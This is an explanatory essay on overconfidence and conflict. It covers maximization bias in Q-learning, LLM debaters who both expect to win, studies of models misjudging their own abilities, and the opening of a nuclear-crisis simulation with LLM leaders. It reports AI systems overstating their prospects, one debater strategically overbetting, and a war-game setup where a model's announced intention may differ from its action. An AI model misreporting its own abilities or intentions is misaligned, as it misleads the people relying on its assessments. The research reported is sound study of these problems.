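Suppose a planner estimates each plan's chance of success by running simulated fights. If the true chance is 50% for every plan, an estimate from 25 fights has a standard error of 0.10. A planner that tests 20 plans this way runs 500 fights and is in the position described above. With 100 times as many fights, it could test 2,000 plans with 25 fights each, and the best would appear to have about an 83% chance of success. If it instead kept to 20 plans and ran 2,500 fights for each, the standard error would fall to 0.01 and the best would appear to have only a 52% chance.

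The planner can also search widely and then test the winning plan again in fresh simulations. Luck in the first round does not carry over to the second, so the new estimate is unbiased however many plans the planner has searched. This takes only a few thousand extra simulated fights and requires no prior. But the planner must report the new estimate whatever it is. If it goes back to the search whenever that estimate is disappointing, luck will again bias the estimate it finally accepts.

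Fresh simulations don't help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose it assumes that supply trucks never break down. Every run will overrate plans that depend on long supply lines, and a planner that searches widely will find the plans that benefit most from this mistake. Running more fights then only makes the planner more certain of the wrong number. Errors of this kind are probably more important in war than sampling errors, because nobody can check a simulator against many real wars. They are also the errors for which a wider search is most dangerous. (Learning algorithms that value a situation by the highest of their noisy estimates have a similar bias.)

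A wider search finds better plans but makes the uncorrected estimates more misleading. Suppose the plans' true chances of winning and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 0.10. A planner that compares 100 plans instead of 20 then raises its real chance against an average opponent from 63% to 68%, while its raw estimate for its best plan rises from 76% to 85%. The planner doesn't need to search less, because it can keep the benefit of the wider search if it corrects its estimates.

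Officials need to know how many plans an AI planner compared before recommending one. If it gives them only its best plan and the figure of 85%, they can't tell whether it tested one plan or 100, and they should discount the figure much more if it tested 100. Bethmann Hollweg was in a similar position when he took the army's timetable for a forecast. A government could require the planner to report how many plans it compared and how the chosen one did in fresh tests. The planner could easily keep such a record, whereas a human staff may not remember how many ideas it dropped.

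## Learning agents that overrate their own actions

A planner that picks the best-looking of 20 war plans makes one inflated estimate. Some learning programs pick the best-looking option thousands of times, and each new estimate builds on earlier inflated ones. Computer scientists call this overestimation maximization bias and have measured it mostly in games and simulations. An agent can reduce it without its opponent's help.

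### How Q-learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent needs to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best choices afterwards. Later rewards count for less in this total because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, for each step of delay.

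Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes its reward r and the new situation s′, and revises its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the agent currently gives to any action in the new situation. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves toward the new value. Suppose an agent values mobilizing its army at 0.30. It mobilizes, receives no immediate reward, and reaches a crisis in which its best action has an estimated value of 0.50. If γ is 0.9, the new value for mobilizing is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate a tenth of the way from 0.30 to 0.45, which gives 0.315.

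A learning algorithm that updates using the highest estimated action value is subject to the optimizer's curse. If two actions in the crisis are each truly worth 0.35, but the agent estimates them at 0.30 and 0.40, the update uses 0.40.

### How large the bias is and how it spreads

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. We can get their result by picturing the errors as m random points on a line of length 2e. The points cut the line into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2e/(m + 1). The highest point lies one gap below the top of the line, so on average the highest error is

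e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

The bias is e/3 with two actions and about 0.82e with ten. It disappears if one action is so much better than the others that no error could make another look better. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a larger bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are good.

The bias spreads because the agent uses the inflated value of a situation to update the action that led to it. When it updates the action before that, it takes another maximum and adds more bias. If every situation on the way to a goal offers m equally good actions, and c is the bias of a single maximum, the total bias after k steps is c(γ + γ² + … + γ^k). The table below assumes ten actions with e = 0.10, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

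| Moves before the final one | True value | Estimated value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

The estimates rise as the goal gets further away, so the agent would rather be 20 moves from the goal than one move away. This is a worst case, but Thrun and Schwartz saw similar failures in a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. Even with the function approximator that worked best, the robot completely failed to learn the task at a discount factor of 0.98. One of the less successful neural networks often overrated actions by 10 or more, although no outcome could be worth more than 1.

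### Roulette and Atari

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the bias with a simulated roulette player. The player could place any of 170 different $1 bets or end the game by walking away, which was worth $0. Nearly every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, so the player should have walked away. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Reducing the learning rate more slowly lowered the estimates, but only to about $9.60 per bet. Every bet returned the player to the same table, so its estimated value included the inflated value of the next bet.

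Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for the same bias in DQN, a program that used a neural network to learn Atari video games from the screen. They compared the network's estimates with the rewards its best strategy actually collected. DQN overestimated its rewards in all 49 games, by varying amounts. These games contained no random events, so limited experience and an imperfect network were enough to produce the errors. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply.

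Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects for the bias, raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. When the programs started from positions in an expert's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The correction didn't help in every game. The score in Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and DQN had already played Pong optimally despite slightly overrating its prospects. These programs are more than a decade old, so the results are better evidence that the bias can hurt performance than of how large it is in current systems.

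### Two estimates instead of one

Van Hasselt's 2010 remedy was to keep two sets of action values and train them on separate experience. The agent uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate its value. Luck that inflated the action's value in the first set does not carry over to the second, much as when a planner retests its chosen war plan in fresh simulations. The bias therefore disappears when all the actions are equally good.

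If the actions differ in value, this double estimator tends to be too low. Suppose one action is worth 0.45 and another 0.35, and the first set picks the better one 80% of the time. The second set's estimate then averages 0.43, which is correct for the actions picked but 0.02 below the value of the best one.

Double DQN takes its second set of values from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some overestimation persists as a result. They trained two sets of values explicitly, which reduced the overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

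Other programs cannot compare every action, because some actions, such as turning a robot's joint, can vary by any amount. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. The actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, even though these methods take no explicit maximum. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved under some basic assumptions that this also produces overestimates, and measured them in simulated robots. Double DQN's shortcut hardly helped, because the actor changed so slowly that the current and older networks were nearly the same.

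Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which can make it too pessimistic. If the critics' errors for an action are independent and uniform between −e and e, the lower estimate is e/3 below the truth on average. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because the actor seeks out overrated actions but avoids underrated ones, so the low values spread less through later updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that underestimation is usually less dangerous. But an agent that avoids an underrated action learns little about it, and *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes too little exploration as a cost of pessimism.

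### When the bias leads to a fight

Suppose an opponent offers an agent a settlement worth a known 0.40. If the agent refuses, it must choose one of ten ways of fighting. Each has a 50% chance of success and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.15, so each is truly worth 0.35, and the agent should settle. But the agent estimates these values with independent errors, spread uniformly between −0.10 and 0.10. On average, the best-looking way of fighting appears to be worth 0.35 + 0.10 × 9/11 = 0.43, which is more than the settlement.

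If the errors keep changing during training and delay doesn't matter, Q-learning averages these maxima and values refusal at about 0.43, so the agent refuses the offer and fights. With a double estimator, the value of refusal averages 0.35, so the agent settles.

If the errors stay fixed instead, the result varies by agent. The next table shows how often agents would refuse the settlement in that case.

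| How the agent values refusal | Average value, one way of fighting | Refuses | Average value, ten ways of fighting | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.35 | 25% | 0.43 | 94% |
| Double estimator | 0.35 | 25% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Lower of two critics | 0.32 | 6% | 0.35 | 24% |

The double estimator removes the bias but not the errors, so a quarter of these agents still fight by mistake. Taking the lower of two critics' values lowers the estimate most when there is only one way of fighting, and in that case there was no bias to correct. If that one way of fighting is worth 0.45 and the critics' errors can be as large as 0.30, the lower estimate averages 0.35, and the agent will usually accept a settlement of 0.40 that it should refuse.

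Two agents that each overrate fighting in this way could still avoid war, even though each would turn down a reasonable offer. Each values fighting at 0.43, so their demands add up to 0.86 and both would accept an even split. But suppose each way of fighting leads to a second choice among ten equally good actions, with errors of the same size. Each agent then values fighting at 0.51 on average. Their demands now add up to more than 1, so the agents are mutually optimistic in the strict sense that no division satisfies both.

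The bias favours fighting only when it inflates the value of fighting more than the value of settling. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all values were too high by the same amount, the agent's choices would stay the same. If the agent above also overrated the settlement by 0.08, it would value settling at 0.48 and fighting at 0.43, so it would settle. In the roulette game, Q-learning inflated all 170 bets almost equally, which hardly affected the choice between them. The inflation did affect the choice between betting and walking away, because the value of walking away stayed at $0.

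Maximization bias therefore favours fighting only where fighting is the less certain or more varied branch. This may often be the case, because a settlement can end a dispute with a known payment while a refusal leads to many further decisions. But an agent might have fought thousands of price wars and know that another would be worth 0.40. It might also have little experience of ten ways of negotiating, each truly worth 0.35, and estimate their values with errors of up to 0.10. If the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.43, the agent will negotiate when it would do better to fight. A developer who wanted to predict the direction of the bias would need to know which options the agent had practised least.

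An agent that acts on an inflated estimate will at least collect evidence against it. The roulette player shows how slow this correction can be, and an agent that represents a company in its first patent dispute won't get 100,000 attempts. A developer could let it practise in simulation, but the practice would have to include settling as well as fighting. (This bias is separate from the selection of bold agents through contests.)

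### Teams of learning agents

The bias can grow when several agents learn to act together, because the number of combined actions rises quickly with each added agent. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 combinations to choose from. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in QMIX, a method that uses a neural network to combine each agent's action values into a value for the whole team. In a task where three slow predators had to work together to catch a faster prey, QMIX's estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed.

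QMIX already used the correction from Double DQN. Pan and colleagues added TD3's correction, which slowed the growth of the individual agents' values but did not prevent the collapse. The weights in the combining network kept growing and magnified the remaining overestimates. Pan and colleagues had more success penalizing estimates that strayed from the rewards the team later received and replacing the maximum with a weighted average over good combinations. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz had suggested relying more on actual rewards and less on estimates.

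*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) argues that overestimation also accumulates while the program adjusts its network, so correcting the maximum alone is not enough. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that QMIX's estimates became substantially too high on maps from the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method averages over combinations of actions that differ from the best-looking one in a single agent's action, and gives more weight to actions with similar effects. It reduced the bias and raised QMIX's win rate from 38% to 76% on one very hard map, but only from 98% to 99% on an easy one.

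Li and colleagues also prove that, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the bias cannot exceed a limit that grows with the square root of the number of agents. Going from one agent to four therefore doubles the limit, from 0.21 to 0.43 if each agent has ten actions and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. In the same example, the actual average bias rises from 0.15 to about 0.39 if all combinations of actions are equally good. But the errors are unlikely to be independent in QMIX, because two combinations that share an agent's action also share the error in its value, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

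In all of these studies, the learning agents were on the same side and shared one reward. They are more like an alliance that overrates its joint operations than like two rivals that each expect to win. Rivals that learn at the same time would have a further source of error, because each one's experience goes out of date as the other changes its strategy. Van Hasselt and colleagues list such changing conditions among the sources of error that can push up the highest estimated value.

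### Language models and the missing test

Most language models trained by reinforcement learning probably do not have this particular bias. Two common training methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), make a model more likely to repeat answers that earned more reward than a baseline. In PPO, the baseline usually comes from a critic, which estimates how well the model will do on average with its current behaviour, not the value of its best-looking action. GRPO has no critic and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Neither method estimates the value of one step from the highest of several noisy action values at the next step.

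The Atari and StarCraft results are therefore weak evidence about how a language model would judge its chances in a dispute. When a model writes that it has a 70% chance of winning, that number need not match any value its training method calculated. But AI companies don't publish all their training methods, and a developer could add learned action values to help an agent choose between plans. A separate program that scores a model's plans and picks the highest-scoring one is also subject to the optimizer's curse, no matter how the developer trained the model.

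None of the experiments described here gave rival learning agents a choice between fighting and settling. The roulette player comes closest because it could walk away, but it had no opponent. The link between maximization bias and conflict therefore rests on arithmetic like that in the fight-or-settle example. To test it, researchers could train some pairs of agents with ordinary Q-learning and others with a double estimator, give them the same disputes, and count how often each group refused a settlement that was better than fighting. They could repeat the test with agents that had practised fighting far more than negotiating. If the arithmetic is right, the ordinary Q-learners should fight too often in the first test and settle too often in the second.

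## Language models that both expect to win a debate

Researchers can learn how a language model rates its chances against an opponent by asking it, but not from how it was trained. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen debate public policy and bet on their own success. On average, both sides expected to win, even when a model was debating a copy of itself.

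### The experiment

Prasad and Nguyen used six motions, including one that governments should regulate private space companies instead of running space activities themselves. They assigned each model a side. Each debate had three rounds, for opening speeches, rebuttals and final speeches. The two models wrote their speeches for each round at the same time and could read only the speeches from earlier rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning the debate and explained its reasoning.

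The experiment had four conditions, with 60 debates in each. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally competent. In one of these three, the model was also told that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning, and in another, the bets were public.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Both sides above 50% at the end | Both sides above 75% at the end |
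|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 95% | 35.0% |
| Copies told "50%" | 50.0% | 57.1% | 62% | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 93% | 33.3% |

If these bets were estimates of the chance of winning a dispute in which fighting cost each side 0.15 of the prize, two different models would be unable to settle at the start, because each would demand about 0.58 of the prize. Two copies of the same model would each demand about 0.49 after their opening speeches, so they could barely reach a deal. By the end each would demand about 0.60, and no deal would satisfy both. Debating would have turned their joint overestimate into mutual optimism in the strict sense. The copies told that their chance was 50% could still settle at the end, but not if fighting cost each of them only 0.02.

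### Measuring overconfidence without knowing the winner

Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won. They asked six AI judges to decide the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous on only 38% of them and favoured the side opposing the motion in 72%.

Overconfidence in these debates can be measured without judging who won. Each debate has one winner, so exactly 60 of the 120 debaters in a condition win. If their bets were calibrated probabilities, they would average about 50%. An average of 72.9% is therefore about 23 percentage points too high, although without verdicts nobody can say which debaters were wrong. This holds even if one side has an advantage. If debaters knew that the opposing side won 72% of the time, those on that side would bet 72% and those on the other would bet 28%, which still averages 50%.

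Two calibrated debaters can both be hopeful if each has private information, like the two strong agents that each forecast 0.70. Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides to have a chance above 75%, which is true only of the actual chances. A debater that has just written an excellent opening speech has some reason for hope before it reads the other side's. But if the debaters were calibrated, others should have written poor speeches and bet low. In the debates between different models, none of the 120 debaters ended with a bet of 50 or less.

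The increase in confidence during the debates is also a mistake. Prasad and Nguyen argue that opposing arguments should moderate a debater's confidence. A calibrated debater might rightly become more confident after reading a weak reply, but the average bet should stay near 50% in every round. The debaters also had less reason to disagree about who would win as the debate went on. When they placed their final bets, both had read the same four earlier speeches, and only the two final speeches were still private.

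### What could explain the high bets

Some of the optimism may come from the experiment's design. Each debater bet after writing a speech that its opponent had not yet answered, so it had always seen one more speech for its own side than for the other. A debater that compared the two cases without allowing for the missing speech would overrate its chances. This might explain the high opening bets, when each debater had seen one speech for its own side and none for the other. It explains the increase in bets less well, because the imbalance was relatively smaller by the end, at three speeches to two.

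The models were also told to write as advocates. The rebuttal template had sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and in the final speech the models had to point out gaps in the opponent's responses. A model that has just written several paragraphs about why it is winning may bet more on itself as a result. Researchers could test this by giving the finished transcript to another copy of the model that has not argued for either side. If that copy gave each side about a 50% chance of winning, the advocacy would be the cause of the overconfidence.

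The bets are an imperfect measure of belief. Prasad and Nguyen described the betting rules in their instructions to another model, which compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning. Each debater had 100 tokens, a winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser forfeited its bet. If the winner only got its own stake back along with its opponent's bet, a higher bet could only increase its losses, so the best bet was 0. If it also received a further amount equal to its stake, a debater should have bet all 100 tokens when its chance of winning was above 50% and none when it was below. Betting one's true probability isn't the best strategy under either reading, as it would be if the debaters earned rewards according to their Brier scores. The tokens also had no value outside the experiment.

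At least one debater took the incentive into account, reasoning that its copy would bet high and so it should bet the maximum too. But the checking model rated 84% to 94% of bets, depending on the condition, as matching the reasoning behind them, so deliberate overbetting probably explains only a small part of the excess.

A verbal habit might explain more of the overconfidence. People often attach a number of about 70% to words such as "probably", and Prasad and Nguyen suggest that the models may have picked up this habit. In an earlier study they cite, college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points. The opening bets between different models had a standard deviation of only 8 points, so the models' answers look much more like a default. Researchers could ask half of the models for the opponent's chance of winning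 instead of their own. If these models also answered 73%, the figure would be weak evidence that a model favoured itself.

The effect differed between models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, raised its average bet from 79% to 93% against other models, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed near 65%. Against a copy of itself, Gemini opened at 43%, and at 36% when its instructions stated that its chance of winning was 50%. These bets varied widely, so Gemini's true average is uncertain, but they show that the 50.0% average in that condition is partly due to errors that cancelled out. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only model that opened with a bet of exactly 50 every time.

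Two inconsistencies in Prasad and Nguyen's paper are reasons for caution. Their tables say the public-bets condition left out the 50% statement, but the instructions they print for that condition include it. They also ran a version with an extra rebuttal round, in which five of the models' average confidence in winning started at 49.7% and ended at 58.6%. They attribute the low start to the choice of models, but the same five started at about 73% against other models and 59% against their own copies, so some other detail of the set-up must have mattered. Confidence rose during the debate in every version, which makes the rise a more reliable finding than the starting level.

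The experimenters ran the debates between February and May 2025, using only models from early 2025 or before. More capable models may judge themselves more accurately. Studies of later models on other tasks offer some evidence on this.

### Whether models know which tasks they can do

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success at programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most could tell harder tasks from easier ones better than chance. Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability increased, but OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

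In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine coding tasks in a row, each of which it could accept or decline. For each task it accepted, the model earned $1 if its code passed all the tests and lost $1 if it did not. They selected the tasks so that half were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. The model could see its earlier decisions and results, and they repeated the experiment with 512 different series of offers.

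Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts, the same share a model with perfect self-knowledge would accept, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero. Every model still overrated its chances after repeated failure. The instructions told the models that failing at an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence, so an agent without this hint might learn less.

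Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to the models' risk aversion. A model that maximized average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, so a slightly lower estimate would seldom change its decision. A risk-averse model has a higher threshold, which can fall within the range of its inflated estimates, so that lowering them slightly changes many decisions.

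The same can happen in a dispute. Suppose an agent is offered 0.55 of the prize and would lose 0.15 by fighting, whatever the outcome. It will refuse if it puts its chance of winning above 0.70. If its estimates across many such disputes follow a bell curve around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will refuse 84% of the offers. If it lowers every estimate by 0.05, it will refuse 50%, and if it lowers them by 0.10, 16%. Partly correcting an agent's overconfidence could therefore prevent most of its fights or hardly any, depending on how close its estimates are to the level above which it refuses.

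Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more because it began to use its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do, not because that ability improved. A model that accepts 100 contracts and can complete half of them breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 that look easiest and succeeds at 35, it earns $20.

Barkan and colleagues also found that nearly all of a model's decisions were consistent with its stated estimates. It accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Nothing depended on the bets in the debates, so this finding doesn't prove that a model claiming an 83% chance of winning would also turn down a reasonable settlement, but it makes that more plausible. Prasad and Nguyen's experiment could test this directly if each debater could choose a guaranteed share of a prize instead of a verdict.

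The third experiment resembled the debates more closely because the models estimated their chances repeatedly. They worked on 499 software problems with up to 70 steps each, and the instructions stressed that the experimenters were judging the accuracy of their predictions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at these tasks, became much less so. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. No opponent was involved, so part of the rising confidence in the debates may come from working on a task for a long time, whether or not anyone is arguing against the model. (The results depend on the tests being right. If a test wrongly rejects a good repair, a model that expected success looks overconfident.)

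### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026) asked six openly available models how confident they were in an answer, presenting the same answer as the model's own message and as a user's message. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

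Two agents that each rate an argument more highly when they have made it themselves can both believe they have the stronger case after reading the same transcript. This is close to the error that the theory of mutual optimism relies on. Further discussion may not bring the agents to agree, as with agents that lack a common prior.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a related tendency to stick to earlier answers. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let it answer again after receiving advice, supposedly from another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when it could not. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment could always see their own earlier speeches, which may have made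 them more stubborn.

The same models were underconfident in another respect, because they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model that is 75% sure of its answer should lower its confidence to about 56% if an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other answer, and raise it to about 88% if the adviser agrees. Kumaran and colleagues found that models reacted to disagreement much more strongly than they should have by this calculation.

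The debates seem to contradict this, since opposing speeches did not reduce the debaters' confidence. But the situations differ. The adviser appeared neutral and came with a stated accuracy, while the debater's opponent was trying to win. The debater also had instructions to defend its side. An agent might therefore ignore an opponent's arguments but too easily accept a claim that appears to come from an expert. A weak opponent could exploit this by presenting its bluff as independent advice.

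### Comparing themselves with others

In another version of the debates, Prasad and Nguyen told each model that its opponent was highly skilled, although it was again a copy. The models apparently ignored this description in their opening bets, which averaged 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.1% they bet when they knew they were facing an equal. Their confidence then rose less than in the ordinary debates between copies, with closing bets of 70.6% instead of 75.2%.

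Researchers have also asked models to compare themselves with people. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models estimate their own and other people's performance on science questions from high school to doctoral level. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B overrated themselves relative to a randomly chosen person, and all three models in the study overrated experts. However, the models were role-playing these people. When a model answered as a layman, it reported lower confidence but got about as many questions right. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' stereotypes about laymen and experts than of how the models rank among real people.

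Xu and colleagues also found that the models underrated themselves on easy questions and overrated themselves on hard ones, as people do in Moore and Healy's work. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. An agent with this pattern would be most overconfident in unfamiliar contests, where it also has the least experience to correct its estimates.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared models with people at answering trivia, predicting the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and recognizing sketches. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups were overconfident beforehand and performed about equally well, but only the people corrected their estimates afterwards. In an extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognize about 10 of 20 sketches, recognized fewer than one on average, and then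 estimated that it had recognized about 14. Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other models. The researchers collected their data over two years, so the overconfidence was not limited to one version of the models.

### Causes in training

Companies usually train a chat model first to predict text, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less well calibrated after the second stage than before it. Earlier studies cited by Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that training on human preferences pushes a model to express certainty even when it is wrong. If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, training will reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct.

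The first stage may contribute too. Text contains more solved problems and successful arguments than failed attempts, so a model has fewer examples from which to learn to recognize its own mistakes. Prasad and Nguyen mention studies in which adding failures to the training data improved performance.

Unlike Johnson and Fowler's evolutionary account, which Prasad and Nguyen also list, these explanations don't require a model to want to win or to have gained anything from earlier overconfidence. It is unclear how much each cause contributes to the overconfidence in the debates. A model's attachment to its own answers could explain why both sides overrate themselves, while a general habit of confident language could explain the high numbers even if models don't favor themselves.

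### Knowing the world and knowing oneself

A model may know a lot about the world and still misjudge how reliable its knowledge is. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models came closer to the truth than a fixed guess of 50% on 89% of the questions about personality, but on only 61% of those from an American health survey. They also gave ranges that they claimed were 95% likely to contain the true value, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

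More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the correct answer 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More time to reason did not consistently improve results. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models attempted 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy differed considerably, but their stated confidence was mostly above 90%.

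An AI system could therefore forecast elections, wars and court rulings well without being able to forecast its own success. Training text covers thousands of past elections and shows how often incumbents lose. It contains much less about the abilities of the model being trained, because people wrote most of it before that model existed. Developers can also score a system's forecasts on thousands of events, whereas an agent may take part in only a few disputes. A model in a debate may also want to defend what it has already argued, a motive it doesn't have when it forecasts someone else's election.

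How much this matters depends on the agent's task. An agent advising a government about a war mainly has to judge two armies, so its skill at forecasting world events should help, although it can still be overconfident. That skill may help less when an agent argues a patent case for a company, because it has to judge its own arguments. The company could ask a separate model to read both sides' arguments with the names removed and estimate who would win.

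### Remedies

Prasad and Nguyen tried several changes to the instructions in debates between copies.

| What the instructions added | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent is an equally competent copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Look at the debate from another perspective | 71.0% | 76.7% |
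| The chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

When each model was asked to consider why its opponent could win, its confidence barely rose during the debate, but its opening bet was no lower. The debaters still ended at about 70% each, which is too high for a deal if each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Telling the models the true odds worked much better, but nobody knows the true odds in a real dispute.

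Models' bias toward their own answers suggests a simple correction. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked a model how confident it was in its answer, they presented the answer as if a user had written it, which improved calibration by up to 26%. This requires no further training, although they acknowledge that it doesn't remove the underlying cause. A developer could do the same in a debate by labelling both sides' speeches as other people's work.

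Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate, before answering a set of questions, how many they could get right. On doctoral-level chemistry, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 48.5 to 16.1 percentage points. On easy questions, the method could widen the gap, as it did for Llama 3 70B on college biology, from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Since that model got 90% of the answers right, it was almost certainly underestimating its accuracy. An agent that underestimated itself in this way would accept poor settlements in disputes it would probably win.

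A model's ranges can be corrected statistically, without relying on the model's own judgment. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which measures how far a model's estimates are from known answers and widens its later ranges accordingly. Suppose a model estimates a value at 40% and gives a 4-point range, from 38% to 42%. If 95% of its earlier estimates were within three range widths of the truth, the corrected range is 40% plus or minus 12 points. In most cases, close to 95% of the corrected ranges contained the true value.

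A developer could correct an agent's estimate of its chance of winning in a similar way, by comparing its past estimates with its results. If the agent had claimed 83% on average in contests that it won half the time, the developer would replace 83% with 50%. The correction is reliable only if new disputes resemble the old ones. It may also fail to prevent a fight if the rival still claims 83%. With costs of 0.15 each, the two sides would demand 0.35 and 0.68, which add up to slightly more than the whole prize.

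## Language models judging opponents in crises and hidden-information games

To estimate its chance of winning, a side has to judge its opponent as well as itself. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment could read almost everything their opponents had written, but in a crisis each side has to guess what the other will do next, and often what it is hiding.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

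The games used seven scenarios, including a race for rare minerals, a standoff over a vital territory, and a challenge from a rising power. In one of the more extreme scenarios, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear first strike, and in another the opponent was trying to overthrow the government. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the state with more territory would win. A state could also win early by building a large enough lead.

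Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, each model assessed the situation, judged whether its opponent's threats were credible, and rated both sides' skill at forecasting. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence as high, medium or low. In the decision step, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions.

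### Forecasts of the opponent's next move

Claude's forecasts were the most accurate. In the table, a positive bias means that opponents acted more aggressively than the model had predicted.

| Model | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
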